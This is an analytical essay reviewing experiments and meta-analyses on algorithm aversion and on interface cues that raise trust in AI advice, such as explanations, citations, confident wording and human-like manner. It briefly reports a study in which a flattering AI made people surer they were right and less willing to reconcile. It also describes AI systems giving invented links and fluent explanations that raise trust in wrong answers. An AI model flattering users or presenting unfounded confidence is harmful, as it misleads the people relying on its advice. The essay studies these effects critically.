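Much of the belief that people generally distrust algorithms comes from five experiments, with about 2,400 participants, in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In three of them, participants acted as business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. In the other two, participants estimated where American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. In both tasks, a statistical model made its own forecasts from the same facts.

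In four of the experiments, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the model's forecasts, human forecasts, both or neither. Those who saw forecasts also saw the correct answers. Everyone then chose whether the model or the human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. The human was the participant in most experiments and a stranger in one.

The model was more accurate in all five experiments. The human forecasts had 15–29% more error for the students and 90–97% more for the states. Even so, participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, and they usually bet on the human. Of those who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% had watched the model beat the human. These people were still less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments the difference could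 have been due to chance.

Betting on human forecasts instead of the model's cost participants money. In the first experiment, participants' own forecasts would have earned them an average of $1.38, compared with $1.78 for the model's. In the larger airline experiment, the figures were $0.30 and $0.49, because people ranked a state 8.3 places off on average, compared with 4.3 for the model.

Participants judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. Seeing the model err lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, while seeing the human make larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. But a low opinion of the model's accuracy doesn't fully explain their choices. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen both sets of forecasts expected the model's errors to be smaller than their own. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident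 in the model and the human chose the human.

Some of the loss of confidence was also justified. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but its actual rate was about 6 in 50. A vendor that encourages such expectations may raise trust at first but lower it once users see a mistake.

Before participants saw the model make any errors, they were more confident in it than in the human. The experiments therefore show that people abandon a better algorithm too readily after watching it fail. Other researchers have often cited them, wrongly, as evidence that people distrust algorithms from the start.

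### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested people who had no record of the algorithm's performance. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both labels were true, because the algorithm simply averaged other people's guesses. The researchers then calculated how far each participant moved towards the advice:

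weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who guessed 143 pounds, saw advice of 163 and then guessed 153 would have moved halfway, putting a weight of 0.5 on the advice. The average weight was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from people. Participants also gave more weight to advice labeled as algorithmic when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The team asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

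People preferred algorithms less strongly when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues and found that 88% of participants would rather bet on the model than on another participant, but only 66% would rather bet on it than on themselves. They suggest that some apparent distrust of algorithms is overconfidence in one's own judgement.

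The team asked 70 American national security professionals and 301 laypeople to forecast events such as Britain's formal notice that it would leave the European Union. Laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, while the professionals largely ignored both. The two groups were about equally accurate with human advice, but laypeople were more accurate than the professionals with algorithmic advice. The evidence about accuracy is thin because it rests on three forecasts, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. Still, the study suggests that a designer who wanted these professionals to use an algorithm would have to overcome their reluctance to take advice from any source.

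People can also prefer an algorithm to a person and still undervalue it. In a further experiment, participants were told that their advice came either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, they should have given the person's advice a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of 1. They gave the person's advice 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but also underweighted it by more.

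This result is the paper's best support for raising trust, and it resembles what Berger and colleagues found across ten datasets, where people adopted only about a third of the AI advice that would have corrected them. But in these experiments, researchers could observe people following advice too little and had almost no chance to observe them following it too much. The model that Dietvorst and colleagues used was always better than the humans, and most of the advice that Logg and colleagues gave was good.

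### Managers who overruled a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) shows how overruling a useful algorithm can harm an organisation. It studied 15 firms that used an online test to hire for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whom they liked. Firms wanted people who would stay, because the typical worker left after 99 days and had spent the first several weeks in paid training.

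After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer. So managers used the ratings enough to make a large difference, though they didn't have to. They also often overruled the ratings. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired, and managers made 22% of the possible exceptions on average.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among workers who had already left, those rated yellow had stayed 12 days less than those rated green, and those rated red another 18 days less, even though managers had presumably picked the yellow and red applicants who impressed them. In firms that recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for more productive workers.

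The researchers didn't assign exceptions at random. They also had no record of job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Comparing managers at the same location reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

The managers also may not have distrusted the test. Hoffman and colleagues point out that a manager may misjudge applicants or prefer certain kinds of people, such as those who share her interests. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of recent experiments in economics, describes similar findings by Kim and colleagues, whose managers overrode algorithms because of prior beliefs or conflicts of interest. A more reassuring interface won't stop a manager who wants to hire a friend, but a firm could limit the number of exceptions or ask her to justify each one.

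### What the pooled studies show

Several teams have combined the results of many such experiments. They report an effect size called *d*, the gap between two groups' average responses divided by the typical spread of responses. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. In the studies below, a negative *d* means people responded less favourably to AI than to a human.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI (*d* = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than humans and that the decision didn't need to account for a person's individual circumstances. When either condition was missing, they favoured humans (*d* = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan's *Why Our Minds Sometimes Say No* (2025), people readily use AI to forecast stock trends, a task that meets both conditions.

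The two conditions call for different responses from a designer. If a patient underestimates how well an AI diagnoses skin cancer, accurate figures could correct her estimate. If she thinks her medical history makes her case unusual, she may be right, and figures about the average patient won't address her concern.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, examined how consumers respond to AI, using 440 effects and 76,142 participants. They found a small average aversion of −0.21. If responses follow a bell curve, this means that the average response to AI would fall at about the 42nd percentile of responses to a human. Their statistical supplement, *Descriptive Statistics*, breaks the average down:

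| Effects included | *d* |
|---|---|
| All | −0.21 |
| Compared with a human expert | −0.27 |
| Compared with a human who was not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI performed worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performed equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performed better | −0.11 |
| Studies from 2015–2019 | −0.42 |
| Studies from 2020 onwards | −0.12 |

The results for a better AI and for a non-expert human are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants were also most averse to the AI when it performed worst, as they should be.

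The effect varies widely around the average. The 95% prediction interval in the supplement, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78. If true effects follow a bell curve, people would favour the AI in about a third of new settings. The two meta-analyses also have conflicting findings on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded worst to them, with a *d* of −0.83 based on only 13 effects, whereas Qin and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger for robots than for algorithms without a body.

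A third meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, may explain some of this variation. It found no significant preference between human and AI advice when people only had to evaluate it. They preferred human advice when deciding whether to follow it, though less so if the decision felt remote from their own lives. For example, people rated AI-generated health plans as highly as human ones but were more likely to adopt a plan that a human recommended. A survey that asks people to rate AI advice could therefore miss their reluctance to act on it.

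### Why a preference is not a measure of harm

Preferring a human doctor to an equally accurate AI doesn't make a patient's diagnosis less accurate. The preference does harm only if the patient acts on it, the AI would have been right where the doctor was wrong, and the error matters. An effect size of −0.21 doesn't show whether these conditions are met. It could describe people turning down film recommendations or correct cancer diagnoses.

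Few of the studies in the consumer meta-analysis come close to measuring harm. According to *Descriptive Statistics*, 15% of the effects concern actual behaviour, 12% come from studies in which participants had something to gain or lose from their answers, and 5% come from field settings. Only 35 of the 440 effects involve an AI that performed better than the human, and 275 are not classified by relative performance. Many of those 275 may reflect reasonable doubts about an unknown system.

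Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, which would suggest that laboratory studies exaggerate it. The separate comparisons in their supplement support that conclusion only weakly. Aversion was somewhat smaller for actual behaviour (−0.14, against −0.23 for other responses) and when participants had something at stake (−0.16 against −0.22), but it was slightly larger in field studies (−0.25 against −0.21). All three differences could be due to chance.

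Some readers of this research nonetheless treat people's preference for human advice as a reason to persuade them to trust AI. The American Marketing Association, for example, recommends empathetic language and natural voices to build that trust, especially in emotionally intense settings such as healthcare. But the preference gives no reason to do this, because it doesn't establish that people would be better off with the AI's advice. To find that out, a company would have to compare human and AI advice on the decisions its customers face.

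Studies that measure the consequences find that people sometimes rely on algorithms too little and sometimes too much. Irlenbusch reviews experiments published between 2020 and 2026, most of which paid participants according to their decisions, and concludes that people are neither generally averse to algorithms nor generally keen on them. In one experiment on hiring, managers failed to hand decisions to a more efficient algorithm because they overestimated their own skill. But Chevrier and colleagues found that participants were more likely to follow bad advice from an algorithm than from a person, and earned less as a result. A campaign to raise trust among people like the managers could increase the losses of people like Chevrier's participants.

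Irlenbusch also describes work by Ivanova-Stenzel in which participants underused both human and AI agents that were demonstrably better than they were. Like the national security professionals, they seem to have been reluctant to give up control to anyone, and a higher opinion of the AI might not change that.

### What carries over to newer systems

Much of this evidence concerns software very unlike the AI of 2026. Dietvorst and colleagues used a statistical model with a handful of inputs, and one of the algorithms Logg and colleagues used was an average of human guesses. Neither could explain its advice, answer questions or adapt to the user. The consumer meta-analysis has no studies newer than 2023, so it includes little research on people who use chatbots every day.

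The average level of aversion is the finding least likely to still hold. It had already shrunk from −0.42 in the late 2010s to −0.12 in the early 2020s. In the later period, judgements about performance or competence averaged almost zero (0.02), while emotional responses (−0.17) and behavioural ones (−0.19) remained somewhat negative. If Qin and colleagues are right, people will shift further towards AI as systems improve and more people come to see them as capable. Systems that tailor their answers to each user may also reduce the worry that software ignores individual circumstances.

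People's reaction to visible errors may matter less than it used to, because modern systems make fewer errors on many tasks and users often miss the ones they do make. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they didn't see. Consistent with this, reliance in the chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues began high and fell only when feedback revealed mistakes. But a rare error by a system that people think almost infallible might shock them more than the frequent errors of a crude model did.

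People's attachment to their own judgement is more likely to have lasted, because it also affects how they treat human advice. Irlenbusch reports a 2026 field experiment in Ghana in which Awuah and colleagues used generative AI to screen applicants for teaching jobs. Full automation did better than human evaluators with AI assistance, because the evaluators ignored the recommendations and reverted to their own idiosyncratic grading. So underuse persists with newer systems, as does overuse. Cheng and colleagues found in the same year that a flattering AI made people surer that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel.

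Underuse could do more harm even as people become more willing to follow AI. Suppose an older system is right in 60 of 100 yes-or-no disagreements with its users, who follow half of its advice without being able to tell good from bad. They get 50 right, 10 fewer than if they had always followed it. If a newer system is right in 90 of 100 disagreements and users follow 70% of its advice, again indiscriminately, they get 66 right, 24 fewer than by always following it. So knowing how averse people are to AI advice, or whether that aversion is shrinking, isn't enough to tell whether underuse is harmful.

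### Whether there is a general deficit to correct

Raising all users' trust in AI would help those who underweight good advice and harm those who take too much bad advice, and designers can't tell from pooled averages which group their users belong to. Raising everyone's trust would make sense if nearly all users trusted AI too little. The best argument that they do is that people tend to underweight good advice. But they do this with human advisers too, and the experiments that found this tendency mostly offered good advice. When researchers offer bad advice, some people take too much of it.

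As with the doctors, more reliance helps only if the tool is right often enough when users disagree with it, and that differs between a hiring test and a chatbot that gives relationship advice. So a campaign to raise trust wouldn't necessarily do more good than harm, even if underuse is the more common mistake.

A general campaign could also fail to reach the people who underuse AI most. The hiring managers in Irlenbusch's survey thought too highly of themselves, and the security professionals ignored advice from every source, so neither group's problem was a low opinion of AI. People who do respond to advice seem to look for signs that it is good. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets and found that only information suggesting the quality of the advice independently predicted how much weight people gave it. If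 users of a reliable tool are cautious because they have no such information, the deployer can provide it without trying to change their attitude towards AI in general.

A deployer that suspects its users underuse algorithmic advice can check this before trying to raise their trust. A call centre could hire strictly by the test for a random sample of applicants, let managers choose among the rest, and compare how long the two groups of hires stay. If the managers' hires stay longer, the firm has no reason to make managers trust the test more.

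## Interface features that raise trust without evidence of accuracy

Someone who asks a chatbot about a mole on her arm can't run a trial first, as a call centre can with a hiring test, so she has to judge the answer from what is on the screen. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes how people do this in a model called MATCH. In this model, a system's trustworthiness depends on its ability, the intentions behind it and the soundness of its process. Users can't observe these qualities directly, so they rely on cues from the AI's answers, from information about how the system works, and from the way people interact with it, including the look of the app.

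Users judge cues either by analyzing them or by applying a rule of thumb. A doctor who sees which symptoms led to a diagnosis can check them against her own knowledge. A patient may assume that any system that gives explanations must be competent, without paying much attention to their content. Other common rules are that machines are more reliable than people and that a product many others like must be good. People use these rules when they lack the knowledge, time or motivation for analysis, so a cue that informs one user may mislead another.

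Liao and Sundar accept rules of thumb, because nobody can analyse everything, but they ask designers to choose cues that are truthful, relevant to the system's qualities and likely to produce well-calibrated trust. They imagine a symptom checker that patients trust partly for its sleek look and chatbot format, which have no bearing on its diagnoses. In *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs*, Wall, Matzen and colleagues call a visual display "trust junk" if a designer uses it to raise trust and it has no meaningful connection to the underlying model or data. They cite research in which more beautiful charts, with vibrant colours, made people more trusting.

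### When a cue is evidence

A cue is evidence that an answer is right only if it appears on a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and a "verified" badge appears on 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the badge appears on 63 right ones and 27 wrong ones. Since 70% of the answers with a badge are right, seeing it should not change a user's confidence. If the badge instead appeared on 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, it would appear on 56 right answers and 9 wrong ones, and seeing it should raise her confidence from 70% to about 86%.

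| Appears on right answers | Appears on wrong answers | Chance the answer is right if the cue is present | Chance if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 54% |
| 80% | 30% | 86% | 40% |

The last column shows that an informative signal must also lower confidence when it is missing. A label that appears on every answer can't help anyone decide which answers to doubt.

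The cue in the middle row is very weak evidence. It should raise a user's confidence by only 2 percentage points, and if it raises her confidence by 20, it has misled her. A designer therefore needs to know how strongly users react to a cue as well as how often it accompanies right and wrong answers. A cue also has to add to what users already know. If a confidence score falls only when a scan is visibly blurred, a radiologist who can see the blur learns nothing from the score.

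### Evidence about a whole system

An independent certificate can be evidence of a tool's overall accuracy, but it can't show which answers are right because it applies equally to all of them. Suppose half the tools on the market are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%, and an auditor certifies 80% of the better tools and 20% of the worse ones. A buyer who doesn't know whether a tool is certified should expect it to be right 75% of the time. If she learns that it is certified, there is an 80% chance it is one of the better tools, and she should expect it to be right 84% of the time. If the auditor instead certifies every tool whose vendor pays a fee, her estimate should stay at 75%.

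Liao and Sundar recommend cues that are expensive to produce, such as certification and thorough documentation, because they are harder to fake. But expense protects users only if the cue is harder to obtain for a bad system than for a good one. A rich vendor can pay for excellent documentation of a poor tool. In their example, the company's internal review board issues the certificate, and they treat patients' respect for it as well founded. If the board approves almost everything the company makes, the certificate is almost worthless. They rank an accuracy figure among the cheapest cues, but a figure that an outsider measured on similar patients would be better evidence than most of the expensive cues.

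*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports large experiments in which a model's stated accuracy affected laypeople's trust, as did the accuracy they observed.

Watching a system perform can also mislead users if someone else has chosen the cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 20% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 80% when it was right. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 46% and 82%.

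The radiologists had some reason to trust the system. A tool that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the last 40 mammograms, would get 10 in a row right by luck only about 3% of the time. But the opening run was bad evidence because the researchers had staged it. A vendor could create the same impression by picking easy cases for a demonstration. Every radiologist saw the run, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference it made.

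### Explanations

An early experiment, reported in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019), suggested that an explanation can raise trust even if it explains nothing. The idea came from a study of 120 people about to use a library photocopier. When someone asked to go first to copy five pages, 60% agreed. Agreement rose to 94% when the person added "because I'm in a rush", and to 93% when the person added "because I have to make copies", which gives no reason for going first.

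Eiband and colleagues asked 30 people to plan meals for their mother with a mock diet app. The mother disliked salad, but the app recommended it for lunch. Ten people saw no explanation, ten saw a real one about calories and nutrients, and ten read that the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

| Explanation | Chose the salad | Agreed that they trusted the algorithm |
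|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Empty | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Real | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The difference in stated trust is striking, but the difference in behaviour is less certain. If the empty explanation had no effect on choices, a gap as large as 0 against 4 would still appear about 9% of the time. The empty explanation also promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the group without explanations apparently didn't see that promise. People who saw the empty explanation may have responded to the promise rather than to the word "since".

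Empty or misleading explanations don't always raise trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge, with an AI's help, whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) ran an image-classification experiment, reported in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, in which people underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans.

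Modern language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested how such explanations affect people without medical training. Each of 623 participants judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged each image with and without advice from an AI that was right about 10 of the 12. Some saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the prediction, similar images, or reasons written by the language model GPT-4V. The table shows how much the advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

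| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations did the most good when the AI was right and the most harm when it was wrong. The language model wrote reasons for whatever the AI had predicted, so having an explanation was no evidence that the prediction was correct. Laypeople also found it hard to tell from the wording whether a prediction was wrong. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma. The explanation was based on the mole's asymmetry, which is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a layperson had little reason to doubt the conclusion.

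People who saw written explanations were more accurate than they had been alone, because the AI was right five times in six and following it more often usually helped. Participants still followed it too little, since they averaged 76% with its help and would have scored 83% by always agreeing with it. If people reacted the same way to a weaker AI, written explanations would be better than the bare prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But if it was right less than about 61% of the time, people would do better alone than with the AI and its written explanations.

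The differences in overall accuracy between the four displays could be due to chance, although written explanations did significantly more harm than the bare prediction when the AI was wrong. Most of the overall improvement came from people recognising harmless moles, so the advice spared them false alarms more than it helped them find cancers.

The team gave a harder task to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the skin condition in each photograph. Wrong advice hardly reduced their accuracy, with or without written explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the study from the lead author's department, quotes Xu as saying that experts can check an explanation against what they know, whereas for others it may "become part of the evidence". This is plausible, and medical students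 did defer to the AI more than the physicians did. But without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers that wrong advice could change. Their results don't show that they would resist bad advice about conditions they usually recognise.

A heatmap may help experts notice errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and heatmaps. The researchers secretly altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to rate suspicion. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own judgement, they followed it in 36% of cases without heatmaps and 18% with them.

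The heatmaps seem to have made experts more selective, but the study's design allows other explanations. Every radiologist saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice, although at least a month separated the sessions. The researchers also altered the AI's advice rather than the AI itself. If the heatmaps still reflected the AI's original output, they would have conflicted with the altered advice and given the radiologists a reason to doubt it. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis and may support the mistake. In the melanoma experiment, where the AI's errors were real, heatmaps did not protect laypeople in this way.

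### Citations

A link to a source lets a reader check whether it supports the answer, but it can also raise trust when nobody opens it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw an answer with reference links, which the researchers randomly made valid or invalid. The invalid links included broken and invented ones. Links made people more likely to trust the answers and more willing to share them, and it made no difference whether the links were valid.

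Participants also trusted the same text less when they believed AI had produced it than when they believed it came from an ordinary search. Invented links raised trust as much as real ones, so a designer who added links to correct what may be an unfair bias would raise trust in false answers too.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while for others they were pages taken at random from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

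According to the paper's abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but the results support this only weakly. Compared with no citations, relevant citations raised trust by about 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13, and the smaller increase could easily be due to chance. So participants seem to have noticed that something was wrong with many of the random links, perhaps from the web addresses that appeared when they moved the mouse over the citation number, though they did this for fewer than 10% of the answers that had citations. Those who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

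The chatbot wrote its answer first, and the researchers then searched for pages that matched it, so even the relevant pages were not the sources of the answers. A reader who assumed they were would have been mistaken. She could still have used the cited page to check the answer, which is the main value of a citation. A chatbot that attaches a link to every answer gives her no evidence until she reads the linked page.

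### Human-like manner

Many chatbots have names, speak warmly and display their answers as if someone were typing. Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, found such features across six popular chatbots after trying ten prompts on each. They worry that people will mistake the typing effect for careful thought. A gradual display can reflect how language models produce text, a piece at a time, but it looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

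It is less clear than designers and critics often assume that a human-like manner makes people more trusting. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with versions of the same chatbot for at least four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a human name and picture, used slang and emojis, varied its response time, showed warmth and asked friendly questions. The least human-like version had a robot icon and kept to a neutral, factual style.

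People saw the human-like version as more human and sent it more messages, but they didn't trust it more. In a game with real stakes, they entrusted almost the same amount to both versions (*d* = 0.002). They also rated the two versions as similarly competent and intelligent, which may explain why trust didn't change. The effect may vary by country. Brazilians reported more trust in human-like versions, and Japanese participants reported less trust in one of them, but these results are only suggestive because each version had about 100 people per country.

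The game measured whether people would risk money on the chatbot, so the results don't establish whether they would take its advice about a mole. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also caution that a voice might have a stronger effect than text, and that people seeking medical advice or emotional support might react differently.

Other research gives conflicting results. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) examined more than 2,000 conversations with 115 participants and found that a chatbot's warmth and apparent understanding of the user affected how much people trusted it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions trusted the models' output less than people who watched one presenting them as tools (4.31 against 4.77).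 This may be because people expect a failure by a human-like system to feel more like a betrayal, as INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* argues.

A friendly manner is an unreliable way to raise trust, and it is evidence of accuracy only if a chatbot is friendlier when it is right. A designer might still have good reasons to make a chatbot pleasant to use.

### Confident wording

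A person who sounds sure is often more likely to be right, because people tend to hesitate when they don't know. Users who judge a chatbot the same way will be misled if it sounds equally sure of everything. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes people accept AI errors more readily, but reports finding no studies that had tested this directly.

An experiment by Jones and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. Chatbots were more persuasive than human partners from the first disagreement (83% against 50%), before participants had any record to judge them by. Participants were clearly more likely to accept true claims than false ones when the claims came from humans. With chatbots, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The chatbots may have persuaded people through better arguments or greater fluency as much as through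 a confident tone. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its explanations sound more confident.

Li and Aral tested highlighting that showed the AI's confidence. Some participants saw answers with orange highlighting on passages the AI was unsure of, and others saw answers that also had green highlighting on passages it was sure of. Both versions lowered trust, but orange alone lowered it more. Nobody saw green alone, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to an answer the AI was sure of throughout. A company that chose its design by how much users trusted the answers would keep the invented links and drop the highlighting.

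The fact that a model answers a question can be evidence that the answer is right, if the model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions. One answers 18 of the other 30 wrongly and declines the rest, so about 80% of its answers are right. The other answers only three of them wrongly and declines the rest, so about 96% of its answers are right.

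Two equally confident answers can deserve very different amounts of trust. A user can't tell from the wording how often the model guesses, but the interface could show her.

### Advice shown before the user has judged

Designers also decide when advice appears. The timing is the same whether the advice is right or wrong, so it isn't evidence of accuracy, but it may affect how much people defer to the advice. Xu and colleagues had some participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others saw it from the start. To give both groups two attempts, the researchers then hid the suggestion from the second group and asked them to reconsider.

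Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but seeing the AI first seemed to make people more deferential. The team counted participants as deferential if every image they got right was one the AI had also got right. Among laypeople, the deferential share was 8.4 percentage points higher when the AI came first, a difference that could be due to chance. Among physicians who saw written explanations, it was 19 points higher. The measure is rough because each layperson saw only two images that the AI got wrong, and someone who misjudged both without any influence from the AI would still count as deferential.

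Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But this gave little protection in Pesapane's mammography study. Without heatmaps, radiologists who read the mammogram first revised their reading towards the altered advice in 34% of cases, while those who saw the advice first followed it in 36%.

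## Correcting underuse by steering users or by building their judgement

A hospital could ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's, which changes the order of events but teaches them nothing about the tool. It could instead teach them when the tool tends to be right. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) use "nudges" for measures that steer behaviour and "boosts" for measures that build competence. Either could correct underuse, but a nudge can succeed without the user learning anything.

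### How nudges and boosts work

One well-known nudge, the Save More Tomorrow programme, asks employees to commit now to saving part of their future pay rises. People give up future money more readily than money they could spend today, and once they have joined they rarely bother to leave. The programme relies on both tendencies without trying to change them.

A boost with the same aim might teach simple rules for saving and help people imagine themselves in old age, so that they could decide for themselves how much to save. Nobody had tested that combination, but Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite a study that taught small-business owners rules of thumb, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers. Learning these rules improved the owners' financial practices more than standard accounting training did.

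The two approaches rest on different views of the mind. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) trace them to two research programmes in psychology. One has catalogued people's systematic errors of judgement, and its followers often regard those errors as very hard to train away, which makes it sensible to design around them. The other studies how people with little time and information still make good enough decisions. Someone who favours boosts doesn't have to accept everything in the second programme, but she must believe that people can learn to decide better.

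A boost needs the person's cooperation, so it has to be visible and she has to know what it is for, and she can decline it. A nudge can work on someone who hasn't noticed it or doesn't understand how it affects her, which is why some critics call nudges manipulative. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff also suggest telling the two apart by withdrawing the measure. If people go back to their old behaviour, it was probably a nudge, and if the new behaviour lasts, it was more likely a boost.

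Some measures fall between steering users and building their judgement. People reason better about medical tests when they read that 10 in every 1,000 patients have a disease than when they read the same figure as a probability, but rewording one problem doesn't help them with the next. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call this a short-term boost and say such boosts largely overlap with "educative" nudges such as nutrition labels. A confidence score beside an AI's answer is similar, because it informs the user but helps only while it is displayed.

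### A doctor who discounts a good tool

Suppose a radiologist often rejects the findings of a tool that is right in most of their disagreements. The hospital could nudge her by filling in the tool's finding on her report by default. She could delete it with one click, but the design relies on her often leaving it alone. Since the form looks the same whether the finding is right or wrong, she would probably accept more correct findings and more incorrect ones. Wrong suggestions can sway people, as Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, where incorrect AI support affected how participants judged defendants in simulated criminal cases.

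The hospital could build her judgement by having her practise on old scans with known outcomes and telling her after each one whether she or the tool was right. Grouping the results by type of lesion might show her that the tool is usually more accurate than she is on small masses but not on calcifications. This training aims at selective reliance, because she learns which of the tool's findings to accept as well as how many.

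The exercise has to be long enough. If the tool is right in 70% of its disagreements with a doctor and she sees 10 of them, there is a 15% chance that it will be right in no more than half. With 20 disagreements, the chance falls to about 5%. A short exercise would therefore convince some doctors that a good tool was no better than they were, and they would learn even less about its accuracy on each type of lesion.

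The withdrawal test alone can't show that a radiologist has learned to judge the tool. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff point out that a repeated nudge may leave a habit behind. After a year of accepting findings that the tool has filled in on the form, she may keep accepting its findings when the form is blank. The hospital would have to test her on new scans, including some that the tool gets wrong.

### Interventions against algorithm aversion

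Most experiments on underuse have tried to make people use algorithms more. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 effects from 32 of these experiments and found a small average effect of 0.23. Changes to the context in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, with a medium effect of 0.55.

Capogrosso and colleagues think the most promising interventions are to tell users how many other people found the algorithm useful and to describe the task in more objective terms. Neither shows users how often the algorithm is right. Their analysis also counts reduced aversion as success, so the 0.23 figure doesn't measure whether people became better at telling good advice from bad.

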